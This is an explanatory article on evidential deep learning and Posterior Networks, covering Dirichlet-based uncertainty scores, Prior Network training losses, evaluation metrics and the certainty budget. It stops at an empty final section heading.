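# Posterior networks and evidential deep learning: single-pass estimates of predictive uncertainty

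## Two kinds of uncertainty and distributions over predictions

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for estimating how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. A standard classifier outputs one probability per class, while an evidential network outputs a distribution over such sets of probabilities. It does this in a single forward pass, meaning one run of the input through one trained network. *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), defines the family by its intended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where the output should return to a uniform prior. Posterior networks are a branch of this family that began with *Posterior Network* by Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), which introduced a model that computes its output from estimated densities of the training data.

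These methods aim to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Charpentier and colleagues illustrate the first with a fair coin and the second with an image of an unknown object. The distinction matters in active learning, where a system selects the examples that people should label next, because new labels can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales (2018) mention this application in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*.

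The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the model. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain that a die roll is random for a model that leaves out the details of the throw, but predictable in principle for one that includes them. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which no richer model could make deterministic. Terminology also varies. Malinin and Gales separate out a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for inputs from a different distribution than the training data, and reserve "model uncertainty" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Charpentier and colleagues use "epistemic" for uncertainty about the class probabilities.

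### Why one probability vector is not enough

A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns one real number per class into positive numbers that sum to one. The result is a first-order prediction, a single probability distribution over the outcomes. With three classes, an output of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is appropriate for an input whose near-duplicates in the training set carried each label a third of the time. It is also appropriate for an input unlike anything in the training set, because there is no reason to prefer any class. A reader cannot tell which case applies from the three numbers or any score computed from them.

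Malinin and Gales demonstrated the effect on synthetic data with three Gaussian clusters, one per class. When the clusters were far apart, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) was low near the data and high elsewhere, so high entropy identified unfamiliar regions. When the clusters were wide enough for the classes to overlap, entropy was high both in the overlap and far from all the data.

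A second-order prediction removes the ambiguity by assigning a density to every probability vector. For three classes, these vectors fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one class, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Density concentrated at the centre means the class probabilities are well established and equal. Density spread evenly over the triangle means every probability vector is equally plausible. Both distributions have the same mean, and a softmax output contains only the mean.

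### The Dirichlet distribution

The usual second-order distribution for classification is the Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), which has one positive parameter per class. For K classes its density at a probability vector p is

Dir(p; α) = Γ(α₀) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K)) · p₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ p_K^(α_K−1)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to real numbers, and α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K is the total evidence. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/α₀, and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(α₀ + 1). The proportions of the parameters therefore fix the mean, and for a given mean the total evidence alone fixes the spread. A common summary is the vacuity, K/α₀, which equals 1 when every parameter is 1 and shrinks towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

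With three classes, Dir(1,1,1) is flat over the whole triangle of possible class probabilities. Its mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), its total evidence is 3 and its vacuity is 1. The standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24, so values from near 0 to well above one half are all plausible. Dir(30,30,30) has the same mean, but its total evidence is 90, its vacuity is 0.033 and the standard deviation drops to 0.05. It describes a three-way lottery whose odds are well known. Dir(88,1,1) has the same total evidence and vacuity as Dir(30,30,30), but its mean is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), so it describes a confident prediction of class one.

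Multiplying the parameters of Dir(1,1,1) by 30 gives Dir(30,30,30), which has the same mean. Malinin and Gales conclude that an ordinary softmax classifier is equivalent to a Dirichlet network that reports only its mean, and that the standard cross-entropy loss places no constraint on α₀, the sum of the parameters. Something else has to determine α₀, and the methods differ mainly in what they use for this.

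### Updating by counting

The parameters have a natural reading as counts. Consider a spinner with three sectors whose probabilities p are unknown, and start from a prior Dir(β^prior). After N spins, N_k of which landed in sector k, the likelihood of the observations is p₁^N₁ · p₂^N₂ · p₃^N₃. Multiplying this by the prior density adds the exponents, and the product is again a Dirichlet density, with parameters

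α_k = β_k^prior + N_k.

A prior whose posterior stays in the same family is called a conjugate prior, and updating it takes only addition. With β^prior = (1,1,1), the distribution is Dir(1,1,1) before any spins. Ten spins with counts 7, 2 and 1 give Dir(8,3,2), with mean (0.62, 0.23, 0.15) and vacuity 0.23. After 87 spins, the posterior is Dir(30,30,30) if they are spread evenly over the sectors and Dir(88,1,1) if they all land in sector one.

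More data narrows the distribution over p without making the next draw any less random. Haußmann and colleagues plot the two-class case for a true probability of 0.35 and samples of 1, 10, 50 and 10,000 draws. After one draw the posterior still looks much like the prior, and after 10,000 it concentrates on the true value. By then almost no epistemic uncertainty remains, but a single draw still has a 35% chance of being one class and a 65% chance of being the other.

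Classification is harder than estimating a coin's bias because every input has its own class distribution. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that we can observe a coin many times to estimate one unknown probability, whereas a training set typically has at most one label for any given input. A classifier therefore has to use labels from neighbouring inputs, assuming that similar inputs have similar class probabilities. Charpentier and colleagues keep the addition rule but replace the real counts with pseudo-counts, the numbers of imagined observations that the model adds to the prior for a given input. Researchers disagree about whether a network can learn the resulting distribution over class probabilities from labels at all.

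### Scores for each kind of uncertainty

Detecting doubtful inputs requires a single number per input, and the literature offers several. The entropy of the mean, −Σ m_k ln m_k, uses only the averaged class probabilities. Malinin and Gales read it as total uncertainty and split it into two parts:

entropy of the mean = expected entropy + mutual information.

The expected entropy is the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, and researchers treat it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It has a closed form, −Σ m_k (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)), where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The mutual information measures how much one observed label would reveal about p, and is an epistemic score. Total evidence and vacuity are epistemic scores too, and low evidence means high uncertainty. The differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself and is highest when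 the density is flat. It is mainly an epistemic score, although Malinin and Gales note that it also reflects some data uncertainty.

Applied to the three cases, with natural logarithms, the formulas give these values:

| Score | Dir(1,1,1) | Dir(30,30,30) | Dir(88,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.122 |
| Expected entropy | 0.833 | 1.088 | 0.113 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
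| Vacuity | 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Differential entropy | −0.69 | −3.33 | −7.00 |

The entropy of the mean is the same for the flat Dir(1,1,1) and the well-evidenced Dir(30,30,30), so it has the same problem as softmax. Mutual information and vacuity separate the two. Differential entropy does too, but it also gives very different values for Dir(30,30,30) and Dir(88,1,1), which rest on the same number of observations. The expected entropy of Dir(1,1,1), 0.833, is somewhat suspect because this "aleatoric" value comes from the prior, with no data behind it. Ulmer and colleagues relay a similar criticism, that early in training a model is also very uncertain about its aleatoric uncertainty, so the additive split may be inaccurate.

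Papers score these uncertainties differently, which affects how to read their results. Charpentier and colleagues use the largest mean probability as their aleatoric score and α₀ as their epistemic score for OOD detection. A score based on the mean isolates aleatoric uncertainty only when there is plenty of evidence. Under Dir(1,1,1), for example, the largest mean probability is 1/3 because there is no data. For vacuity, Haußmann and colleagues use K/α₀, while the survey by Ulmer and colleagues prints K/Σ(α_k + 1), which would give Dir(1,1,1) a value of one half. Both formulas rank inputs in the same order.

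### The same quantities from many forward passes

Sampling methods estimate these quantities from several forward passes. Bayesian inference would average the predictions over a distribution on the network's weights, but that integral is intractable for a deep network, so practitioners draw samples. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network and switches off a random selection of its units on every pass. In both cases, M passes yield M softmax vectors. The entropy of their average is the total uncertainty, the average of their entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference, the mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose three networks output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Their average is uniform, with entropy 1.099, and each network's output has entropy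 0.112. The epistemic part, which measures the networks' disagreement, is therefore 0.987. If all three had output (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), it would be zero.

The computation required grows with M. Charpentier and colleagues ran dropout ten times per input and trained ten separate networks for the ensemble. The ensemble therefore multiplies the computation needed for training as well as for prediction. A Dirichlet network directly outputs a density over the triangle instead of M points. Ulmer and colleagues compared the approaches on the Iris dataset, which contains flower measurements from three species, using 50 networks, 50 dropout passes and one Dirichlet network. For a test point in an empty region roughly equidistant from the three clusters, the ensemble and dropout predictions still favoured two of the species, while the Dirichlet network produced an almost flat density. This toy example has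 only three test points, so it illustrates the intended behaviour but gives little support for a general ranking of the methods.

This saving has drawbacks. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes Dirichlet-type networks as single models that emulate an ensemble and yield the same uncertainty measures, but with the predictive performance of one ordinary network, which is typically worse than an ensemble's. A single set of weights also contains no information about which other weights would have fitted the data. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out estimating epistemic uncertainty through the weights, as Bayesian methods do. These networks use the spread of the Dirichlet instead.

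### How researchers grade the estimates

Calibration concerns the class probabilities. When a calibrated classifier's confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by bin size. Its value depends on the choice of bins, as Haußmann and colleagues warn.

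The Brier score does not use bins. For each example, it sums the squared differences between the predicted probability of each class and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), then averages these sums over all examples. Lower scores are better. With three classes, a uniform prediction scores 0.67, a prediction of 0.98 for the correct class scores below 0.001, and 0.98 for a wrong class scores 1.94. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Charpentier and colleagues print the formula without the square and multiply all their scores by 100, so their figures are not directly comparable with Brier scores from other papers.

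Both measures depend only on the mean of the Dirichlet. Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(30,30,30) get the same Brier score on every example, so a good score is no evidence that α₀ is sensible. There is also no correct answer to check α₀ against because, as Bengs and colleagues stress, epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data and has no ground truth. Researchers therefore rely heavily on an indirect test, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which measures how well an uncertainty score separates in-distribution (ID) inputs, drawn from the training distribution, from OOD inputs, drawn from another source.

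AUC-ROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives that a threshold catches against the share of negatives that it flags by mistake, for every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so random ranking gives 0.5 whatever the group sizes. Malinin and Gales used it to measure how well uncertainty scores separate handwritten digits from characters in the Omniglot dataset, which were the OOD inputs and counted as positives. When they added strong noise to the inputs in training and testing, the AUC-ROC of an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The differential entropy of their Dirichlet network, which they train with OOD examples, fell only from 100.0% to 99.8%. But the same network's mutual information fell to 22.3%, far worse than chance, so a score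 meant to measure epistemic uncertainty is not guaranteed to detect OOD inputs.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are positives) against recall (the share of positives that are flagged). A random ranking scores roughly the share of positives in the test set, so the baseline depends on which class counts as positive. If one pools the CIFAR-10 test set (10,000 images of objects) with the SVHN test set (26,032 images of house numbers), a random ranking scores about 0.72 with the house numbers as positives and about 0.28 with the objects as positives. Malinin and Gales use OOD inputs as the positives, while Charpentier and colleagues use ID inputs.

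Charpentier and colleagues also use AUC-PR to measure what they call confidence calibration, with correct predictions as positives. This score measures how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, which differs from calibration in the usual sense. On their Sensorless Drive data, which consists of motor-current measurements in 11 classes, two of them held out, the ensemble scored 99.99. Its accuracy was 99.37%, so a random ranking of its predictions would have scored about 99.4.

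## Networks that output class evidence directly

Cross-entropy leaves the total evidence α₀ free, so a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution needs another training signal to set α₀. Malinin and Gales (2018) trained a network towards hand-chosen target distributions, sharp for ID inputs and flat for a sample of OOD inputs, and called it a Prior Network. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) used only labelled training data and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes. In both of these direct evidential networks, the last layer outputs the Dirichlet parameters, and no density model ties them to the location of the training data.

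### Prior Networks

A Prior Network has the architecture of an ordinary classifier. Its last layer produces one real number z_k per class, and the Dirichlet parameters are α_k = exp(z_k), so the mean of the distribution equals the usual softmax output. Only the training differs: it pushes the output toward the flat Dir(1,…,1) for out-of-distribution inputs and toward a sharp Dirichlet near the labelled class's corner for in-distribution inputs. The sharp target's total evidence is a hyperparameter, and its mean is 1 − (K−1)ε for the labelled class and ε for each of the others. Without ε, the target would collapse into a spike at the corner, which makes the loss hard to optimize.

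The loss uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL[q‖r] is the average of ln(q/r) over draws from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The 2018 version puts the target first, an order known as forward KL:

L = E_ID KL[Dir(α^target) ‖ Dir(α(x))] + E_OOD KL[Dir(1,…,1) ‖ Dir(α(x))].

The second term needs OOD inputs during training. Malinin and Gales suggest using either a different real dataset or synthetic points on the boundary of the training data. The differential entropy of their network separated SVHN house numbers from the ID data, CIFAR-10, with an AUC-ROC of 98.5%, against 90.8% for the entropy of an ordinary network. The classification error rose from 8.0% to 8.5%.

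Forward KL fails where classes overlap, as Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, showed a year later. They rewrote the target for an input with label c as

β_k^(c) = β + 1 if k = c, and 1 otherwise,

with β = 100 for ID inputs and β = 0 for OOD inputs. With three classes, the ID targets are Dir(101,1,1), Dir(1,101,1) and Dir(1,1,101). Suppose that the training inputs in some region carry each label a third of the time. The network then has to fit one Dirichlet to a mixture with a separate peak in every corner. Forward KL heavily penalizes a fit that has little density where the target has much, so the best fit stretches towards all three corners. It is about Dir(0.22,0.22,0.22), with a total evidence of 0.66. The flat distribution has a total evidence of 3, so a region full of training data ends up with less evidence than the target for OOD inputs.

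Reverse KL swaps the arguments, KL[Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(β^(c))]. Averaged over the labels, this loss equals, up to a constant, the divergence from a single Dirichlet whose parameters are the average of the targets:

β̄ = Σ_c P(c|x) β^(c).

In the example, the target is β̄ = (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which gives a sharp peak at the centre of the triangle, the right shape for a well-documented three-way tie. Its total evidence is 103, the same as for an unambiguous input. The designer chose this total, so it would be the same after ten training examples or ten million. A Prior Network's α₀ therefore indicates whether an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution, and should not be read as a pseudo-count.

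Changing the loss had a large effect on accuracy. Without auxiliary losses, the forward-KL network misclassified 14.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the reverse-KL network 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. OOD detection depended more on the choice of OOD training data. The reverse-KL network for CIFAR-10 was trained with images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as its OOD sample. It reached an AUC-ROC of 98.2% on SVHN and 95.7% on scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, compared with 89.5% and 93.2% for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Tiny-ImageNet, also object images, as the OOD sample, the reverse-KL network scored 100.0% on LSUN but 57.8% on CIFAR-10, not far above chance, where the ensemble scored 76.5%. Malinin and Gales attributed this failure to the classifier and the OOD training data rather than to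 the loss.

### Evidence, belief masses and vacuity

Sensoy and colleagues took their interpretation from Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalization of probability theory that allows belief in sets of outcomes as well as in single ones. Mass on the set of all classes expresses "I do not know". Subjective logic, a formalism built on this theory, uses one belief mass b_k per class and one uncertainty mass u for the whole set, and translates them into a Dirichlet distribution. If e_k ≥ 0 is the evidence for class k, then

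α_k = e_k + 1, b_k = e_k/α₀, u = K/α₀, and u + Σ b_k = 1.

The uncertainty mass u is the vacuity. The evidence e_k plays the role of a pseudo-count added to the flat prior β^prior = (1,…,1).

Sensoy and colleagues work through a case with ten classes. With no evidence, every belief mass is 0, the vacuity is 1 and the distribution is Dir(1,…,1). If the belief mass for class one rises to 0.8 and the others stay at 0, the vacuity is 0.2. The Dirichlet parameters sum to 10/0.2 = 50, of which 40 is evidence for class one, and the distribution is Dir(41,1,…,1). The mean probability of class one is 41/50 = 0.82, which is its belief mass of 0.8 plus a tenth of the vacuity.

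The network itself needs only one change. A ReLU, the function max(0, o), replaces the softmax, so that each output o_k becomes non-negative evidence. The loss is the expected squared distance between the label, written as a vector y with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and a probability vector drawn from the predicted Dirichlet. With m_k = α_k/α₀ it has the closed form

L = Σ_k [ (y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(α₀ + 1) ].

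The first part is the prediction error and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues also tried the negative log of the mean probability, ln α₀ − ln α_y, and the uncertain cross-entropy, ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where α_y is the parameter of the labelled class. They chose the squared error because the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable performance in their experiments.

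This loss alone leaves some evidence on wrong classes, so they added a penalty,

λ_t · KL[Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1,…,1)], with α̃_k = 1 for the labelled class and α̃_k = α_k for the others.

Resetting the parameter of the labelled class to 1 limits the penalty to evidence for the wrong classes. The weight of the penalty after t passes through the data is λ_t = min(1, t/10), so it grows over the first ten passes. This gives the network time to learn to classify examples that it gets wrong early on, which could otherwise settle at the flat distribution.

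For the prediction Dir(41,1,…,1), the squared-error loss is 0.042 and the penalty is zero if the label is class one. If the label is class two, the loss is 1.64 and the penalty at full weight is 13.4. When the prediction is correct, the loss always falls as evidence grows. With 400 units of evidence for class one instead of 40, it drops from 0.042 to 0.0006. The formula does not include a count of nearby training examples, so how far the evidence grows depends on the network and its training.

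Sensoy and colleagues tested their method on LeNet, a small convolutional network. On handwritten digits the evidential version was 99.3% accurate, against 99.4% for an ordinary network. When they rotated an image of the digit 1, the ordinary network confidently labelled it 2 at angles between 60 and 100 degrees, whereas the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five, and trained on digits and tested on letters. In both cases the evidential network, which had seen no OOD data in training, was less confident on the unfamiliar images than dropout, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Sensoy and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean class probabilities, because the competing methods do not output vacuity. The results therefore cannot show whether vacuity distinguishes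 missing evidence from ambiguity.

Larger tests have been less favourable. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package, *probly*, to compare uncertainty methods on ImageNet with ResNet50, a much deeper network. Evidential deep learning and Posterior Network both scored below a single ordinary network on selective prediction, in which the classifier abstains on the inputs where its predictions are most uncertain. Both were also among the worst methods at detecting photographs of textures and wildlife as OOD.

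### Four objections to learned evidence

Charpentier and colleagues motivated Posterior Network with four objections to Prior Networks. Only one, that total evidence has no upper limit, also applies to the method of Sensoy and colleagues.

Charpentier and colleagues first object that Prior Networks need OOD data in training, which a developer may not have because OOD inputs are by definition unlikely to turn up. They trained a reverse-KL Prior Network on handwritten digits, with uniform noise as the OOD sample, and plotted its uncertainty over a two-dimensional feature layer. The network assigned low uncertainty to regions without any digits. The method of Sensoy and colleagues trains on ID data only.

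A related objection is that no finite OOD sample can represent everything outside the training distribution, and Charpentier and colleagues call the attempt "hopeless". The results of Malinin and Gales suggest a more moderate conclusion. A network that had seen only CIFAR-100 images as OOD examples also recognized house numbers as OOD, although they look quite different, so some generalization occurs. But it can fail badly, as the near-chance 57.8% on CIFAR-10 after training with Tiny-ImageNet shows, and a developer cannot know beforehand which OOD inputs a given sample covers.

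The remaining two objections concern the values the network can output. First, a direct evidential network may assign any amount of evidence to any input, so its pseudo-counts summed over the input space have no upper limit and can far exceed the number of training examples, N. Second, a network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so far from the data its outputs change linearly along any straight line. Where an output rises, the exponential in a Prior Network converts it into exponentially growing evidence. With the ReLU evidence of Sensoy and colleagues, the growth is only linear, but the vacuity still tends to zero. Their penalty cannot prevent this because it applies only at the training inputs. Posterior Network instead derives its evidence from a normalized density, which limits the total.

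Prior Networks can also output parameters below 1, because exp(z) is less than 1 for any negative z. Such a Dirichlet has its density concentrated along the edges and corners of the triangle, as in the Dir(0.22,0.22,0.22) that forward KL produces. Its parameters cannot be read as counts, since 0.22 would mean −0.78 observations on top of the flat prior. Reverse KL removes the incentive for such values, but Charpentier and colleagues object that the architecture still allows them. Setting α = e + 1 prevents them, because evidence cannot be negative.

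### Training examples without a gradient

Keeping evidence non-negative also creates a training problem. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) found that evidential networks fail to learn from training examples for which they output zero evidence in every class. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) extended the analysis in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* and reported that a network with ReLU evidence and the squared-error loss reached only about 36% test accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network.

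The cause lies in the chain rule. Training adjusts the output o_k in proportion to the gradient

∂L/∂o_k = ∂L/∂e_k · ∂e_k/∂o_k,

and the second factor is the slope of the activation function that converts outputs into evidence. The slope of the ReLU is 0 for every negative output. SoftPlus, ln(1 + exp(o)), has the slope 1/(1 + exp(−o)), and the exponential has the slope exp(o). Both slopes approach 0 as the output becomes very negative. An example that yields no evidence for any class therefore yields no gradient either, whatever its label. The KL penalty of Sensoy and colleagues cannot help, since it only removes evidence from wrong classes. It can even move misclassified examples towards this zero-evidence region, where learning from them stops.

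The table below gives the gradient of the loss ln α₀ − ln α_y with respect to the true class's output, for a ten-class classifier that outputs the same number o for every class. The last two columns give the extra gradient from a regularizer that Pandey and colleagues propose.

| Activation | Loss, o = −1 | Loss, o = −5 | Regularizer, o = −1 | Regularizer, o = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
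| SoftPlus | −0.184 | −0.006 | −0.76 | −0.99 |
| Exponential | −0.242 | −0.006 | −0.73 | −0.99 |

A softmax network with cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.9 in both situations, because only the differences between its outputs matter. Pandey and colleagues prove that the exponential gives the largest gradient of the three activations when all outputs are negative. The table shows that this advantage shrinks as the outputs become more negative. The slope of the exponential is 1 + exp(o) times the slope of SoftPlus. This factor is 1.37 at o = −1 and only 1.007 at o = −5, so the two activations are nearly equivalent where evidence approaches zero.

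The exponential has a clearer advantage when a wrong class has a lot of evidence. With 1,000 units on one wrong class and none elsewhere, the gradient that reduces this evidence is about 0.001 for ReLU and SoftPlus, and 0.99 for the exponential. Without a penalty on incorrect evidence, ReLU and SoftPlus networks therefore barely correct their most confident mistakes.

The regularizer of Pandey and colleagues acts on the output of the true class, o_y:

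L_cor = −ν · o_y if o_y < 0, and 0 otherwise, with ν = K/α₀.

The weight ν is the vacuity, and they treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient on o_y is then −ν, which is close to −1 when evidence is absent and moves toward zero as evidence accumulates. They replace the activation with exp(o) for negative outputs and o + 1 for positive ones. This keeps the exponential's slope at low evidence and stops evidence from growing exponentially at high outputs. The full loss adds L_cor to one of the evidential losses and to the penalty on incorrect evidence, which still phases in over ten passes.

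Pandey and colleagues reproduced the learning failure by training a LeNet with ReLU evidence on four digit images, without dropout or the KL penalty. Its training accuracy rose to 50% and stayed there because two of the images had fallen into the zero-evidence region. They report consistent improvements from the regularized models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, on 100-class problems with one or five labelled images per class, and on the restoration of degraded face photographs. The networks ranged from LeNet to vision transformers, and the tabulated results are averages over three training runs.

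These experiments address the accuracy gap. The regularizer makes the network learn from every label, but it doesn't determine the correct amount of evidence. Pandey and colleagues describe their work as separate from the debate over whether evidential uncertainty is reliable.

### Replacing the Dirichlet distribution

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, changed the family of distributions instead. A Dirichlet with all parameters above 1 has a single peak, so it cannot represent the state in which an image is clearly a 0 or clearly a 6 but the network cannot tell which. Their model predicts a flexible Dirichlet distribution, which has two further quantities: a vector of allocation probabilities q, one per class, and a positive number τ. It is a mixture of K ordinary Dirichlets that share the same base parameters,

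p ~ Σ_k q_k Dir(α + τ·1_k),

where 1_k is a vector with a 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. Each component adds τ units of evidence to a different class. Three output layers on one network produce α, q and τ, so prediction still takes one pass. The ordinary Dirichlet is the special case τ = 1 and q_k = α_k/α₀.

For three classes with α = (1,1,1), q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and τ = 20, the extra parameters produce an equal mixture of Dir(21,1,1) and Dir(1,21,1), with one peak at each of two corners of the simplex. Its mean is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04). The ordinary Dirichlet distribution Dir(11,11,1) has the same mean but a single peak midway between those corners. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the class probabilities, summed over the classes. This gives 0.385 for the two-peaked distribution and 0.023 for Dir(11,11,1), out of a total uncertainty of 0.54 for both.

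The mean prediction also has a simple form,

m_k = [α₀/(α₀ + τ)] · α_k/α₀ + [τ/(α₀ + τ)] · q_k,

a weighted average of an evidential prediction and a softmax prediction. The weights vary with the input. Yoon and Kim train with the expected squared error under the new distribution plus the squared distance between q and the label. They drop the KL penalty and limit the size of the network's outputs through spectral normalization, which bounds how fast each layer's output can change.

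Yoon and Kim tested the model with a mix of clean and deliberately ambiguous handwritten digits as ID data and pictures of clothing as OOD data. Standard evidential deep learning gave ambiguous digits and clothing heavily overlapping epistemic scores, and gave some clean digits high scores too. The flexible model separated the three groups, and Yoon and Kim report state-of-the-art results with clean, noisy and unbalanced training data.

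They want epistemic uncertainty to rise from clean digits to ambiguous digits to OOD inputs, but this criterion for success is open to question. If the training set contains plenty of similar ambiguous digits with conflicting labels, the ambiguity is aleatoric, and the appropriate prediction is one sharp peak between the classes. Two peaks are appropriate when more data would settle which class is correct. Separating the three groups shows that the score is useful for sorting inputs, but not that the model has correctly divided aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

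### Evidential language models

Since 2025 researchers have also applied evidential learning to large language models. Li, Rügamer, Bischl and Rezaei (2025), cited in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (2026), use an information-theoretic version to calibrate these models. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) aims to estimate uncertainty more efficiently through distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs.

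*EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies the Dirichlet arithmetic to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that a search system has fetched. Because fluent text can hide weak support, the method converts each retrieved passage into evidence and tracks uncertainty using the link between Dirichlet parameters and belief masses.

Vacuity measures only the amount of evidence, so it does not show whether sources contradict each other. Suppose that passages supply 20 units of evidence for one answer, 20 for a second and none for a third. The belief masses are 0.47, 0.47 and 0, and the vacuity is 0.07, the same as if all 40 units had supported one answer. Detecting the contradiction requires a separate measure of conflict. Vacuity also depends on the number of candidate answers. Ten units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.17 for a yes-or-no question and 0.29 for a question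 with four options, so a single threshold for declining to answer could treat the two questions differently even with equal evidence.

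## How Posterior Network turns a density into class counts

Posterior Network computes the evidence for an input from an estimated density, so the evidence depends on where the training data lie. Because a density must integrate to one, it can be high around the training examples only if it is low elsewhere. The method therefore needs no out-of-distribution examples during training.

### From an input to a Dirichlet distribution

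An encoder network, which can have any architecture, maps the input x to a vector z in a low-dimensional space of features called the latent space. Charpentier and colleagues used six latent dimensions by default and found that the latent space needs no more dimensions than there are classes, which is enough to give each class its own direction.

Each class has a normalizing flow, which computes P(z|c), the density of class c at the point z. A normalizing flow starts from a simple density, typically a standard Gaussian, and reshapes it through a series of invertible layers. If g is the function that maps z back to the starting space, then

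P(z|c) = P_start(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|.

The determinant measures how much g stretches volumes around z, and multiplying by it keeps the integral of the density at one. Charpentier and colleagues mostly used radial flows, whose layers expand or contract the space around a learned centre. Such a flow adds 80 parameters per class, while VGG16, one of their encoders, has 138 million.

The model then multiplies each density by N_c, the number of training examples in class c, and adds the result to a flat prior:

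β_c = N_c · P(z|c), α_c = 1 + β_c.

This is the conjugate update from the spinner example, with the pseudo-counts β_c in place of real counts. Suppose there are three classes with 5,000 training examples each. If the density at z is 0.004 for class one and practically zero for the others, class one gets 20 pseudo-counts and the output is Dir(21,1,1). An image that could be a 0 or a 6 might land where both of those classes have a density of 0.004, which gives Dir(21,21,1), with substantial and equal evidence for the two classes. An image of something other than a digit should land where all the densities are near zero, and the output is then the flat Dir(1,1,1).

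A flow could also model the density of the raw inputs, but Charpentier and colleagues cite deep generative models of images that failed to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. Density estimation is also difficult in thousands of dimensions. A small latent space avoids this problem and keeps the features that matter for classification.

### The certainty budget

Since each density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts of class c add up to

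∫ N_c · P(z|c) dz = N_c

over the whole latent space, and the pseudo-counts of all classes add up to N, the size of the training set. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. Training raises the density where the training examples lie, which forces it down everywhere else.

Two limits of the mean prediction follow. By Bayes' theorem, N_c · P(z|c) = N · P(c|z) · P(z), where P(z) is the density of all classes together. The mean probability of class c is therefore

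m_c = (1 + N · P(c|z) · P(z)) / (K + N · P(z)) = u · 1/K + (1 − u) · P(c|z), with u = K/(K + N · P(z)).

The weight u is the vacuity. As the density falls to zero, u tends to 1 and the prediction approaches the uniform 1/K. As the density grows, u tends to 0 and the prediction approaches P(c|z), the class probabilities given by the flows and the class sizes. The variance of each class probability then tends to zero, so only aleatoric uncertainty remains. With ten classes and P(c|z) = 0.9, the mean probability of class c is 0.17 with one unit of evidence, 0.50 with 10, 0.82 with 90 and 0.89 with 990.

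Charpentier and colleagues describe the high-density limit as the true class distribution, but this holds only if the flows fit the data well. They also derive both limits for a fixed encoder and fixed flows, whereas training changes the encoder and the flows.

The budget applies to the latent space, and an encoder can map very different inputs to the same point. An anonymous reviewer of Charpentier and colleagues' NeurIPS 2020 paper objected that a density over latent features may therefore miss some anomalies in the inputs. For example, if an encoder ignores image backgrounds, a digit gets the same evidence on a bizarre background as on a normal one. The total evidence over the input space can still be infinite, which was one of the objections to Prior Networks. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger guarantee for inputs very far from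 the training data, but for a successor model.

### Why a pseudo-count is not a count of neighbours

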